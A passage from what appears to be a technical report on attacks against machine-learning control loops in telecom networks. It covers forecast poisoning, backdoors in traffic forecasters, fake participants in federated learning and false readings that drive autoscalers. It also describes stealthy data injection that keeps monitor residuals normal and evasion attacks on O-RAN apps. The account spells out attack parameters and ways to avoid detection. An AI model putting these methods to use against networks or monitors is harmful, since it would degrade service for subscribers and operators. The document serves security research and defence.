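Suppose a simple forecaster predicts the load for next Monday at 8 p.m. by averaging the last four Mondays, and the true load is 100 units. A customer who generates pointless traffic and then stops, as in the earlier example of the nightly traffic, can raise the forecast to 140 by adding 40 units on each of the four Mondays. A large customer could also do the reverse. If it normally accounts for 40 of the 100 units and moves them to another operator for four weeks, the forecast falls to 60. When the customer returns, the load is 100 units but the network has planned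 capacity for only 60. The forecast then takes four weeks to recover fully. Real forecasters are more complex, but they also rely on past traffic, which customers can influence.

The two errors have very different consequences. Suppose 100 packets arrive per millisecond and the operator provides 10% more capacity than the forecast. In the simplest textbook queue, with random arrivals and a single link, the average delay in milliseconds is 1 divided by the gap between capacity and load.

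| Forecast | Capacity (packets per ms) | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (100) | 110 | 0.10 ms |
| 8% too high (108) | 118.8 | 0.05 ms |
| 8% too low (92) | 101.2 | 0.83 ms |
| 10% too low (90) | 99 | Grows until packets are lost |

An 8% over-forecast nearly doubles the spare capacity, from 10 units to 18.8. The operator pays for idle equipment, but the customer gets slightly better service. An 8% under-forecast makes the delay eight times as long, which could break an SLA that promises a maximum delay. With a 10% under-forecast, the link can't keep up with the traffic. An attacker can therefore harm a service by lowering the forecast only slightly. Over-forecasting can still hurt customers if several services share one pool of capacity, because what the loop reserves for one is unavailable to the others.

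*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) derives a limit on detecting such load in radio networks with learned control. Below a threshold, an attacked network and a normal one produce identical observations, so no detector can tell them apart, however much data it trains on. The result concerns the inputs to a running controller, but the same reasoning should apply when the operator later uses those inputs for training.

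How a model learns also affects how it can be attacked. ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) distinguishes offline models, which have separate training and operating phases and are evaluated entirely in a test bed, from online models, which are evaluated continuously both inside and outside the test environment. With an offline model, the operator can compare the new version with the old one. If a model updates itself continuously, an attacker can change it in many small steps, none of which looks like a sudden break.

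*Online AutoML* (2026) tested such gradual learning on Internet of Things network data. It poisoned the data stream for five continuously updated models by flipping labels or adding noise. With adversarial training, under the strongest poisoning, the best model kept an F1 score of 90.4% against flipped labels, and another kept 93.3% against noise. Models that learn from a stream can thus be defended to some degree, at least against these fairly crude kinds of poisoning.

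### Backdoors

By comparing forecasts with the actual load, an operator can detect poisoning that makes every forecast worse. A backdoor avoids this detection because the model forecasts normally until the trigger appears.

Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeGuard*, describe how an attacker can corrupt the forecasts of a model that predicts many related series at once, such as the load on every road in a region. The attacker picks a few moments in the training record and, in some of the series, inserts a short trigger pattern just before each moment and false values just after it. During training, the model learns to predict those values after the trigger. Later, the attacker reproduces the trigger in the live data, and the model forecasts the false values for the affected series while its other forecasts stay the same.

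In the experiments, the attacker altered 3% of the time steps and 30% of the series. Each model read 12 time steps and predicted the next 12. Under the strongest attack tested on road-traffic data, the average error on normal inputs was 17.6. When the trigger was present, the forecasts differed from the attacker's chosen pattern by 14.2 on average, so the models followed that pattern slightly more closely than they predicted real traffic.

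The team adapted 13 existing defences to forecasting. Discarding suspicious training samples helped little, because most of the series in each poisoned sample were clean and masked the altered ones. Retraining on trusted clean data helped somewhat. The team's own method, which checks each series separately, moved the forecasts much further from the attacker's pattern, to an average difference of 39.3.

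Nguyen and colleagues used road-traffic, weather and electricity data, not telecom data. A mobile operator's load forecaster has a similar structure, with one series per cell, so the attack could plausibly work there too. It would be hard to carry out, though. To alter 30% of the series, an attacker would need to edit the operator's stored data or control the load in nearly a third of the cells. A single customer is unlikely to manage this, but a supplier of training data or a dishonest partner domain might.

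Far less poisoning may be enough to compromise an attack detector. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that changing 0.001% of the training data, or ten records in a million, created effective backdoors without reducing the models' performance on clean data. The study used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset that describes network flows with more than 80 features.

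The figure refers to edited records in a dataset. An attacker planting the same records through live traffic would again face the constraints on which packets can be sent. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) calls poisoning such constrained data remarkably difficult, even though its own backdoor worked at low poisoning rates without changing any labels. The low rates therefore matter most for operators who buy training data, use public datasets or let several parties write to a shared store. A routine accuracy test won't protect them, because it is unlikely to include the trigger.

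### Dishonest participants in joint training

Operators may not want to collect all their raw data in one place because of privacy or data volume. Federated learning avoids this by having each participant, such as a base station, train a model on its own data and send only the model's parameters to a central server. The server combines the parameters into a shared model and sends it back, and the cycle repeats.

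The server never sees the participants' data, so it can't check whether the parameters they send reflect real traffic. If it averages what it receives, one participant can distort the result. Suppose nine base stations send 10 for some parameter and the tenth sends -90. The average is 0, but the median is still 10, which is why researchers have proposed medians and similar rules as protection.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, tested whether such rules hold. They trained a shared forecaster on real mobile internet traffic from Milan, using 100 randomly selected base stations, and injected fake stations amounting to 20%. The attack used no traffic data and no knowledge of the server's combination rule. In every round, the fake stations sent parameters designed to pull the shared model towards a reference model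 chosen in advance.

The forecaster's average error rose from 0.211 to at least 100, the cap on the scale. This happened under all eight existing combination rules tested, including the median. The median probably failed because the fakes all pushed in the same direction, so each round shifted it a little further. A new rule that discards outlying values for each parameter reduced the error only to about 72, which is still useless for planning.

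The share of fakes made a large difference. With the median rule, the error was 0.229 at 5% fakes and 0.258 at 10%, which is still 22% above normal. This smaller rise may be the more worrying result, because an operator would quickly notice an error that had grown several hundredfold but could mistake the smaller one for a change in users' habits. The attack works only if fake base stations can join the training. Zhang, Fang and colleagues argue that imitating a station takes fewer resources than breaking into a real one. If the operator authenticated every participant, the attacker would have to compromise a real station.

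*Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the University of Ottawa and Ericsson, simulates how compromised stations affect a network of one large cell and 20 small ones. Each small cell uses a learned model to choose between staying active, sleeping and sleeping deeply. The model's reward rises with traffic carried and falls with dropped packets and energy use. The attacker controls the sleep application in three of the 20 small cells.

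| What the three cells do | Throughput | Energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the rewards in about 5% of their training records | -10.2% | -3.9% |
| Send artificial parameters that resemble honest ones | -36.5% | -28.7% |
| Train for the worst result while staying close to the shared model | -69.3% | -79.5% |

The cells that poisoned only their data did the least harm. The server combined their models with 17 honest ones, which limited the damage, as did the clean records in their own training data. Clean records did not limit the damage from cells that manipulated the parameters directly. In the worst case, the network lost most of its throughput and most of its energy efficiency, which the models were meant to improve, because the cells switched off at the wrong times.

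Differences between honest cells made the attackers harder to find. When the researchers gave every cell the same traffic and number of users, the poisoned models stood out. With realistic differences between cells, the honest models also differed widely from one another, so a defence that looked for outliers risked excluding an honest cell with unusual traffic. One well-known rule, which keeps only the model closest to all the others, restored throughput to at most 74.6% of its normal level under the strongest attack.

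A defence inside each cell worked better. Each cell keeps its own model and compares that model's decisions with those of the shared model. If the decisions differ too much, the cell stops learning from the shared model and relies on its own data. Under the strongest attack, this defence restored nearly all of the throughput and at least 94.2% of the energy efficiency. The defence depends on each honest cell having enough sound data of its own to recognise bad decisions from the shared model, and a newly installed cell would not have that data.

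## How does the closed loop amplify a false input?

In a closed loop, a model's mistake changes the network, and the next measurement comes from the changed network. The loop then either reverses the mistake or adds to it, depending on that measurement. The loop amplifies a false input when its response to that input makes the effect larger, longer-lasting or more widespread.

### A fake fault event

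Benzaid and Taleb describe an attack that fakes the fault event in the opening example. The attacker sends the domain's data-collection service a report that a VNF isn't responding when it is working normally.

The loop handles this false report like a real one, and the data services store a copy. As in the opening example, domain intelligence may attribute the reported problem to a link and request a configuration change to reroute the traffic, or attribute it to overload and request more resources for the VNF.

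The rerouting does limited harm by itself, because it only moves traffic from one working path to another. To gain more, the attacker needs further access. Benzaid and Taleb assume that the attacker can also hijack the response to the configuration request, so that the new path runs through a switch the attacker controls, where the attacker can intercept the traffic. Scaling can do serious harm without this extra access, because the VNF receives resources it doesn't need, and if this goes far enough, the infrastructure has none left for other functions.

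Benzaid and Taleb argue this from the architecture and did not run the scenario. ETSI's 2026 study repeats it, also without measurements. Neither source discusses the next cycle, when the loop measures again. The damage depends heavily on what the loop measures at that point. A direct test of the VNF would contradict the fake event, and ETSI's 2019 architecture allows a repair workflow to include a test. But if the loop only checks for further events from the same source, the attacker can send another fake event, and the loop will try another remedy.

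### A scaling loop in numbers

Suppose a service carries a steady load of 70 units and has a capacity of 100, so its utilisation is 0.7, which is also the loop's target. At each step the loop applies this rule:

new capacity = current capacity × reported utilisation / 0.7

Kubernetes, which *SPARK* (2026) describes as the de facto standard for running applications in containers (self-contained software packages), can automatically adjust the number of copies of an application. Its *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives a rule of the same form. In an example from Kubernetes (2025), 50 copies of a web application run at 90% utilisation against a target of 75%, so the software raises the number to 60.

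An accurate reading equals the load divided by the current capacity. When we put that into the rule, the current capacity cancels out, and the new capacity is the load divided by 0.7. One accurate reading therefore brings the capacity back to 100, however wrong it was before.

Suppose an attacker falsifies a single reading and reports 0.9. The capacity rises to 100 × 0.9 / 0.7, or about 129. The next accurate reading is 70/129, or about 0.54, and the loop returns the capacity to 100. The operator has paid for some idle capacity during one step.

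If the attacker instead adds a constant bias b to every reading, the rule becomes:

new capacity = (load + b × current capacity) / 0.7

The capacity stops changing when it equals load / (0.7 - b). With b = 0.2 that is 70/0.5 = 140, or 40% too much. The first step adds 28.6 units and each later step adds two-sevenths of the one before, so the total added approaches 40. The reported utilisation is then 0.7, so the loop appears on the operator's dashboard to have met its target, while the true utilisation is 0.5.

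Finally, suppose the reading is stuck at 0.9 whatever the capacity. Every step multiplies the capacity by 0.9/0.7, and nothing in the rule stops the growth.

| False input | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false reading of 0.9 | 129 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Constant bias of 0.2 | 129 | 137 | 139 | 140 | 140 |
| Reading stuck at 0.9 | 129 | 165 | 213 | 273 | 351 |

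All three attacks begin with a reading of 0.9 and cause the same first change, but they differ in how later readings respond to the added capacity. Feedback corrects the effect of the brief error. It only limits the effect of the constant bias, which it can do because the biased reading still falls as capacity grows. The stuck reading doesn't fall at all, so capacity reaches 3.5 times its proper level after five steps and keeps growing until it meets a limit. A constant bias of 0.7 or more has the same result, because the bias alone meets or exceeds the target, and no amount of capacity can bring the reading down to that target.

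False low readings can do serious harm sooner than false high ones. If the reading is stuck at 0.5, the capacity falls to 71 after one step. After two steps it is 51, which is too little for a load of 70. As with the traffic forecasts, a low error breaks the service, whereas a high error mainly wastes money.

The rule's tolerance can weaken the correction. By default, Kubernetes does nothing while a reading is within 10% of the target. This prevents needless changes, but it can also let the error from a false reading persist. For example, a false reading of 0.775 raises capacity by 11%. The next accurate reading is 0.632, just inside the 10% range, so Kubernetes does not reverse the increase.

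### Distorted readings in an experiment

Equipment faults can distort readings much as an attacker would. In *Quantifying Autoscaler Vulnerabilities*, Park (2026) ran a normal workload on two groups of virtual machines in Amazon's cloud and introduced a five-minute fault in one of them. Park then used Kubernetes' scaling rule to calculate how many machines each group should have, given its readings.

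When a disk stopped responding and then came back, the backlog pushed processor use towards 100%. In the worst cases the rule doubled the number of machines. With a target of 85% utilisation, disk faults added about $258 a month to the bill. A router fault that delayed incoming traffic by 200 milliseconds left the processors waiting for data, so they looked less busy and the rule removed machines that the workload still needed. That cut the bill by $103 to $138 a month but risked poor service.

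Park calculated these decisions from recorded readings and kept the machines unchanged during the test, so the experiment measures only the first step of the error, not the feedback that follows.

Park's calculation also used the highest reading from a 15-minute period. This helps with planning for peaks, but it could make a brief error persist. If a loop applied such a rule every three minutes, one false peak could determine five decisions in a row. In the scaling example, a single false reading of 0.9 would then have the same effect as a reading stuck at 0.9.

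### Action before review

Benzaid and Taleb warn that full automation can repeat a small, isolated error widely and quickly. An engineer who misreads an alarm may also add unneeded capacity, but will probably check the result before adding more.

With the stuck reading, the capacity after n steps is (0.9/0.7)ⁿ times its original level. If the loop takes one step a minute, capacity reaches 3.5 times its original level after five minutes and 12 times after ten. At one step a second, it reaches 12 times in ten seconds. In practice, the loop would run out of equipment or reach a limit set by the operator, but it could do so before anyone had read the first alert.

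Even a quick correction restores only capacity. It can't recover dropped packets or undo an SLA breach. If the loop has sent traffic through an attacker's switch, the attacker still has any data they copied after the loop moves the traffic back.

### Delay and oscillation

The scaling example assumes that each reading reflects the loop's last change, but real machines take time to start and measurements take time to arrive. Suppose each decision relies on a reading from one step earlier, and the attacker changes a single reading to 0.9.

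The loop raises the capacity to 129. Its next reading is untampered but dates from before the change, so the loop leaves the capacity at 129. It then receives two readings of 0.54 and cuts the capacity twice, first to 100 and then to 78, when one cut would have been enough. The capacity is now too low, and the loop overcorrects in the other direction. The capacity keeps swinging between 78 and 129, although the attacker has done nothing since the first step.

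With a delay of two steps, the swings grow. The sixth decision leaves a capacity of 60 for a load of 70, so one falsely high reading has caused a shortage. A loop can avoid this by making smaller corrections or by waiting until its last change shows up in the measurements. Either remedy makes it slower to respond to real changes in demand.

An attacker can also cause such swings deliberately. In *DDoS and Cloud Auto-Scaling Mechanism*, Cohen Gadol (2016) analysed what she called the Yo-Yo attack, which also appears in a later conference paper, *DDoS attack on cloud auto-scaling mechanisms*, by Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides (2017). The attacker sends a burst of traffic to a cloud service, which is slow until the extra machines have started. The attacker then stops, leaving the owner paying for idle machines, and sends another burst once the loop has removed them. The load measurements are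 accurate throughout, so the attack relies on misleading content rather than tampering.

Cohen Gadol calculated the effects for a medium-sized shopping site with ten machines. Each burst triples the normal traffic. The loop waits one minute before adding or removing machines, and the change takes another two minutes. The table compares a constant flood with two Yo-Yo attacks, one on a loop that adds all the machines at once and one on a loop that adds them one by one. All figures are averages relative to normal operation.

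| | Constant flood | Yo-Yo, machines added at once | Yo-Yo, machines added one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack traffic | 200% | 100% | 100% |
| Extra machines | 200% | about 166% | about 100% |
| Extra load per machine | about 0% | about 100% | about 30% |

Under a constant flood of traffic, the loop adds enough machines to handle the load, so the owner mainly loses money. The Yo-Yo attack uses half as much traffic and costs the owner nearly as much when the loop adds machines all at once. It also slows the service repeatedly. The loop that adapts faster handles the flood better but is harmed more by the Yo-Yo attack.

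Cohen Gadol also ran the attack against a simple web server in Amazon's cloud, adding 40 requests per second to a normal load of 10. The number of machines rose and fell as the model predicted, and response times followed a pattern similar to that of the predicted load. Errors continued for a while after the attack traffic stopped. Cohen Gadol suspects that clients were repeating their failed requests, which would have kept the load high, and that Amazon's load balancer needed time to recover.

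In 2021, Ben David and Bremler-Barr tested whether faster scaling solves the problem in *Kubernetes Autoscaling*. Kubernetes can start a copy of an application in less than 30 seconds. But when its virtual machines are full, it needs new ones, which took about two minutes to start in Google's cloud. The attack added 20 times the normal traffic for ten minutes in every thirty, and the number of virtual machines rose from 4 to 32.

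The economic damage, measured as the average number of extra virtual machines relative to normal, was 5, compared with 7 for a constant flood that used three times as much attack traffic. Performance loss was greater than under the flood, but smaller than in a similar service that scaled virtual machines directly. Part of the cost arose because the software was set, as a precaution, to keep idle copies for five minutes after a burst and the empty virtual machines for ten minutes more. *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes* (2026) also notes that a short flood can have a prolonged effect once it triggers scaling.

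*SPARK* argues that most work on automatic scaling still focuses on performance and efficiency and overlooks the difference between legitimate and malicious traffic. The Yo-Yo experiments used web servers and fixed scaling rules, not telecom functions or trained models, but a VNF that scales the same way should have the same weakness. A forecasting model could prepare for regular bursts, but only by reserving capacity for the attacker's traffic.

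### Small inputs that move a lot of traffic

A loop can also amplify an input in a single step, if its decision rule lets a few measurements determine what happens to many users. *(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) studies this in networks that use live traffic to control themselves. The study is not limited to ML, and the system in its main experiment does not use any.

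That system, Blink, detects broken paths by monitoring a small sample of flows, for example 64, for each group of destination addresses. When half of the sampled flows resend packets, Blink infers that the path has failed and moves all traffic for those addresses to another path. It uses this fixed threshold rather than a trained model.

An attacker can fake the resent packets but must first get enough flows into Blink's sample. Blink removes a flow when the flow ends or sends nothing for two seconds, and it empties the whole sample every 8.5 minutes. In one traffic record, a legitimate flow stayed in the sample for 8.37 seconds on average. The attacker's flows keep sending packets, so they stay in the sample until Blink next empties it.

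Suppose 5.25% of the flows are malicious. In 8.5 minutes, a place in the sample could be reassigned about 61 times, with a 5.25% chance each time that it goes to a malicious flow. The chance that it never does is 0.9475⁶¹, or about 4%. Meier and colleagues calculated that malicious flows would fill half the sample after 172 seconds on average. They then ran Blink in an emulated network with 2,000 legitimate and 105 malicious flows, and half the sample was malicious after about 200 seconds. An attacker who controls about one flow in twenty could thus make Blink reroute all the traffic to a destination.

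They describe, but do not test, attacks on two other systems. Pytheas, which tries to improve the quality of services such as video streaming, comes closest to ML. It tries different options, learns from the quality that users report and applies its decisions to whole groups of similar users. If some members of a group falsely report poor quality, Pytheas may lower the video quality for everyone in it. An attacker on the network could also slow some users' connections to one content server. Entire groups might then leave that server, though it has no fault, and overload another.

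PCC controls how fast a computer sends data. It tries slightly higher and lower rates, measures the results and moves towards the better rate. It therefore learns from feedback but has no trained model. An attacker who can drop packets on the path can make both rates look equally good. PCC then repeats the test with larger differences, up to 5% either way, and never settles on a rate. The effect on one flow matters little, but many flows to the same destination could cause sizeable swings in the traffic arriving there.

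The Blink result, measured in an emulated network, shows that a small input can have a large effect. It also shows that replacing a model with a simple rule doesn't remove the danger. Blink's weakness comes from how it samples traffic and how much it changes based on that sample.

### When a monitor misses the false input

A monitor could stop the amplification if it detected the false readings. Control engineers have studied this problem for systems such as power grids, where they call the attack false data injection. A typical monitor uses a model of the system to predict the next measurement. It subtracts the prediction from the actual measurement and raises an alarm if the difference, called the residual, is too large.

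In the scaling example, a monitor that assumes a steady load predicts a utilisation of 0.54 after capacity rises to 129. A reading stuck at 0.9 differs from that prediction by 0.36, which is easy to spot.

A more careful attacker could invent a load that grows by 2% per step and report the utilisation that this load would cause. The first reading is 0.714, only 0.014 above the target. The loop adds 2% to the capacity, the invented load grows again, and the next reading is still 0.714. Real demand can easily vary by 2%, so the monitor is unlikely to raise an alarm. After 35 steps the capacity has doubled. With Kubernetes' 10% tolerance, the capacity would still rise, but in larger and less frequent jumps.

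Control theory defines such attacks precisely. *A Graph Theoretic Characterization of Perfect Attackability and Detection* (2015) calls an attack perfect if it moves the system away from its normal state while the residuals stay the same as in normal operation. No monitor that relies on those residuals can detect it. *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (2020) allows a stealthy attack to change the residuals by a small, bounded amount, and calls a system vulnerable if such an attack can make its error arbitrarily large. For a common type of monitor, the alarm rate during such an attack approaches the ordinary false-alarm rate as the permitted change in the residuals shrinks.

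*Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) notes that some estimators, such as those in power grids, can treat the system as static. An attacker can deceive them by adding values that fit the system's equations. In a system that changes over time, constant values of this kind aren't both hidden and effective, so the attacker must keep changing the false data along with the system. The invented load meets this condition because the attacker recalculates the reading after every change in capacity.

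The attacker can also avoid detection by keeping the number of false alarms at its usual level, since a sudden drop might make operators suspicious. *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021) considers an attacker who does this while slowly biasing sensor readings. The paper assumes the attacker knows the system, the monitor's settings and its current predictions. An insider or someone with a stolen copy of the management software might know all this, but an ordinary subscriber would not.

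An attacker must also falsify every measurement that the monitor compares. If the operator counts requests at the edge of the network as well, an invented load will be missing from that count. A tenant who generates real but pointless traffic doesn't have this problem, because the load appears in both measurements.

The monitor can check the controller's actions as well as the sensor readings. *On the Stealth of Unbounded Attacks Under Non-Negative-Kernel Feedback* (2025) examines when a false input that grows without limit can stay hidden from such a monitor. In the scaling loop, a fast-growing false input would show up in the number of machines even if every utilisation reading looked plausible, but a slow-growing one could still be mistaken for rising demand.

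Most of these results assume linear systems with known equations, but telecom networks are rarely like that. Their software, customers and traffic keep changing, which makes it hard for an attacker to calculate a perfectly hidden input. But the operator's predictions are also less precise, so a monitor must tolerate larger residuals to avoid constant false alarms, and the attacker may therefore need less precision.

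### Training on the loop's own results

A loop's actions also affect the data it collects. If its models later learn from those data, a false input could distort their training as well. ETSI's 2021 study lists this risk but does not measure it. The traffic forecaster described earlier shows how it could arise.

Suppose a large customer's absence lowers a forecast based on a four-week average from 100 units to 60. If the network records the full demand of 100 once the customer returns, the forecast recovers in four weeks. But a network may record only the traffic it carries. If the operator provides 10% more capacity than the forecast, the network can carry only 66 units on the first Monday after the customer returns. The next forecast averages in 66 instead of 100, so it rises only to 61.5.

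In this case the network doesn't have enough capacity again until the thirteenth Monday. The loop has extended the shortage from four weeks to twelve. If the operator provides exactly the forecast capacity, the network records 60 units every week, so the forecast never recovers. The operator can avoid this by also recording rejected or delayed requests, so that the training data reflect demand.

Fault diagnosis could have a similar problem. Suppose the loop receives the fake event about a silent VNF, identifies a link as the cause and reroutes the traffic. A test then shows that the VNF is responding, as it was all along. The knowledge store now contains a fault, a diagnosis and an apparently successful repair. If the operator trains a root-cause model on such records, the model may become more likely to identify the link as the cause next time. A person reviewing the record might not notice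 the error, because the test result is accurate.

If an attack detector wrongly labels a customer's traffic as malicious, the loop blocks the traffic, and the operator never sees evidence that it was harmless. If the detector's labels then become training data, the next version is trained to repeat the mistake. An attacker who can provoke a few such errors might therefore cause lasting damage without access to the stored training data.

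### Spread between loops

A false input can also reach loops that never received it directly. ETSI's 2026 study describes several routes but doesn't measure how far or how fast an error would travel along them.

If an attacker alters the goal that a superior loop delegates to its subordinates, every subordinate may work correctly towards the wrong result. An attacker could also cause this by altering the messages that pause or resume a loop, because they can include instructions about what a subordinate should do in the meantime.

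Escalation passes errors to higher management levels. In the fake-fault scenario, the loop can't repair a VNF that isn't broken. If the attacker keeps sending the event, each remedy seems to fail, and the loop may eventually pass the problem to the E2E level along with a list of failed repairs. That list could make the false fault look more serious than the original event did.

The error can then spread to other domains. In ETSI's example, a domain reports a sudden rise in traffic to the end-to-end (E2E) level, and the superior loop responds by delegating analysis or decisions to loops in a second domain. If an attacker has falsified the location of the affected resources, the second domain's loops change the wrong equipment, and the whole service may fail.

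Peer loops can pass errors back and forth, because one loop's decisions and predictions can serve as inputs to another's analysis. Suppose loop A makes an error of 10 units and passes half of it to loop B, which passes half of what it receives back to A. B's error starts at 5, and A then receives 2.5 more. The additions shrink, and the errors settle at about 13.3 for A and 6.7 for B. If each loop passed on the whole error, the total would keep growing. The arithmetic is the same as in the scaling loop with a constant bias, but no single loop's records would show the error's whole path. ETSI notes that peers have difficulty coordinating protection because neither is responsible for the other.

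An error can spread through shared knowledge to a loop that starts much later. In ETSI's design, a superior domain may share stored data with a subordinate to help the subordinate's models learn faster. When one domain shuts down for maintenance, another can take over its duties, and the new domain's loop may receive the old one's knowledge. If that knowledge includes the false record of a successful repair, the new loop will have the same error, even though the attacker never had access to its domain.

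ETSI warns that a compromised loop could spread malicious actions to its peers and subordinates if the trust evaluation system doesn't detect the anomaly in time. Trust scores may also miss a loop that an attacker has fed false input but not compromised. In ETSI's example, the score depends on signs such as anomaly alerts, uptime, response delay and known software vulnerabilities, and a healthy loop that passes on a false diagnosis could do well on all of them.

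## What happened when researchers attacked control loops in radio networks?

Much of the experimental evidence comes from O-RAN, because outsiders can build and test it. In a traditional radio network, the measurements and the control software stay inside one supplier's equipment. O-RAN's open interfaces pass the measurements to controllers that can run other companies' applications. Researchers can install open-source controller software from the O-RAN Software Community, write an application for it and connect it to a test network. Some test networks are public, such as Colosseum, a large emulator with real radios.

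Researchers avoid running these tests on operators' live networks. Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025), in *How to Poison an xApp*, point out that any loss of performance would affect subscribers. Catalan-Cid, Aleixendri and Betzler (2026), in *ONDT*, cite operational risk and cost as reasons to test even ordinary closed loops on a virtual copy of the network. The results below therefore come from simulators, emulators and laboratory radios. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) gives an overview of such experiments and describes attacks on machine learning models as prevalent.

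The attacks target xApps on the near-real-time RIC and rApps on the non-real-time RIC. xApps receive measurements over the E2 interface, and several can share one database, called the shared data layer. rApp loops are slower, often taking minutes or hours. The non-real-time RIC is part of the operator's management and orchestration system, so rApp loops are the closest O-RAN has to the service loops in ZSM.

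### A cell that misreports its own condition

The attack in *Rogue Cell* targets traffic steering, which moves phones between cells to improve their connections. An anomaly detection xApp identifies phones with poor service and reports them to the steering xApp. A quality prediction xApp then estimates the throughput each phone would get in its current cell and in neighbouring ones. If the estimate is higher for a neighbouring cell, the steering xApp requests a handover, which moves the phone to that cell.

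The prediction depends on KPIs that the cells report about themselves. An operator that runs every cell has little reason to falsify them. *Rogue Cell* considers a network that several operators share, where one of them wants more users than its cell should get. Extra users could be worth money if, for example, the operators divided revenue according to the traffic each carried.

The attack is called APATE, for "adversarial perturbation against traffic efficiency". The dishonest operator trains a substitute for the quality prediction model and uses it to find changes to the cell's KPIs that should raise the predicted quality. The cell then includes the altered KPIs in its ordinary reports. The operator doesn't need to break into the controller or change the handover commands.

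For their test, the researchers simulated the phones, cells and radio signals, and connected the simulator to the controller software that the O-RAN Software Community distributes. The loop was closed because handovers changed which cell served each simulated phone, and the cells then reported again.

During the attack, the dishonest cell served an average of 10.61 users, compared with 4.27 without it. That is 2.485 times as many, or about 149% more. The paper's abstract reports the increase as 248.5%, but that figure is the ratio of the two averages.

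Normally, a crowded cell reports worse KPIs, so its predicted quality falls and fewer phones move there. The cell sending false KPIs can hide its crowding, which disables this correction, much like the stuck reading in the scaling example. Even if the anomaly detector flagged the badly served phones again, the predictor would probably still overestimate their current cell's quality. The averages don't show whether the cell kept gaining users or soon reached a steady number.

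*Rogue Cell* also presents a detector, MARRS ("monitoring adversarial RAN reports"). It is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress normal data and reconstruct it. It reconstructs data poorly when they differ from its training data, and this raises an alarm. MARRS works on sequences of reports and learns how they relate across the network, so it can detect a cell whose KPIs don't fit its surroundings. It classified malicious cell activity with 99.2% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.978.

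These scores apply to an attacker who ignores the detector. The researchers did not test an attacker who knows about MARRS and looks for KPIs that mislead the predictor but are consistent with the rest of the network. Such an attacker would have less freedom, because an extremely attractive report might be unusual. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 149% would remain.

### An application that corrupts shared data

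In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) used a malicious application that runs inside the controller alongside its victim. The application reads the victim's inputs and outputs and writes to the data the victim uses. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's model. O-RAN's security requirements include certificates for applications and limits on what each may access, so the attack depends on a lapse in these controls, such as a role that allows writing where it should allow only reading.

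The first victim was an xApp that uses a model to detect interference in phones' transmissions from spectrograms, which are images of a signal's strength at each frequency over time. The malicious xApp recorded the victim's predictions for 3,000 spectrograms, half of them with interference, and used this data to train substitute models. The best substitute matched the victim's predictions 99.6% of the time.

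Speed was a harder problem than copying the model. With FGSM, calculating a change for one spectrogram took about 1.4 seconds on a light substitute model and 4 seconds on the most accurate one. The xApp's loop takes at most a second, so 64.5% of the spectrograms would have passed unaltered with the light substitute and 87.5% with the accurate one. The attacker therefore calculated a single change in advance, called a universal perturbation, and added it to every spectrogram. It isn't tailored to any one spectrogram, but it takes almost no time to apply.

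The perturbation had to be fairly large to fool the victim model. The table shows the victim's accuracy when the universal perturbation was generated using the light substitute model. The limit is the most that any value in the image could change, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Limit on the change | Victim's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.9% |
| 0.3 | 84.7% |
| 0.5 | 59.8% |

Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time because the two classes are equally common, so an accuracy of 59.8% is better than chance, but it can still be disastrous. If the xApp recognised every clean spectrogram, for instance, it would find only about a fifth of the interference. But an operator who keeps the original data for comparison should easily notice a change of up to half the scale.

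The network test used real radio signals, with one user device, a base station and a jammer. When the xApp detects interference, the base station adapts how densely it packs data into the signal so more of the data survives. Under attack, the xApp missed the interference and the base station used a fixed setting. More data blocks arrived damaged, and throughput fell. Gajjar and colleagues plot the full distributions but don't give an average loss. When the attack calculated a new change for each spectrogram, its effects were uneven because it was often too late.

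The second target was an rApp that saves power by switching off spare cells. Each site in the test has a coverage cell, which serves a wide area, and two smaller capacity cells for busy periods. The rApp's model uses the load on these cells and their neighbours to decide which capacity cells to switch on or off. Gajjar and colleagues trained it on 40 days of load data from a city's mobile network, recorded every 15 minutes.

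Here the attacker tried to cause a particular mistake, because switching off both capacity cells at a busy time does more damage than a random error. With the largest changes, the best black-box attack produced the chosen action in 68.8% of attempts and a wrong action of any kind in 90%. With changes of up to 0.1, the rates were 14.6% and 25.2%.

The researchers then ran the attack on a commercial emulator with three coverage cells and six capacity cells. The false input made the rApp switch off two capacity cells during peak hours. Users of those cells moved to the overlapping coverage cell, which was still serving its own users, and throughput dropped suddenly, so the attack also harmed users whose cell had stayed on.

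*Black Box Evasion Attacks on Data Driven Open RAN Apps* (Khoja, 2026), a set of slides on the same work, describes the attacker's main difficulty as the time limit on the fast controller and the large number of cells an rApp manages on the slow one. One many-step method took almost 30 minutes to calculate a separate change for each of 500 inputs. At that rate, an attacker could prepare about 250 changes in the 15 minutes between measurements, which is enough for a town but probably not for a national network. A universal perturbation avoids this limit as well.

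### Controllers that learn from rewards

Many radio controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and learns to choose actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers have tested three kinds of attack on these controllers: manipulating the inputs to a trained controller, planting a backdoor during training and corrupting the rewards.

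Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing O-RAN Security*, attacked the inputs of an xApp that decides which cell each phone should use. They simulated five layouts of six cells and 50 phones. Their main measure was the coverage rate, the data rate that 95% of phones reach or exceed. Without an attack, the xApp's coverage rate was 54% higher than with a simple rule that connects each phone to the cell with the strongest signal.

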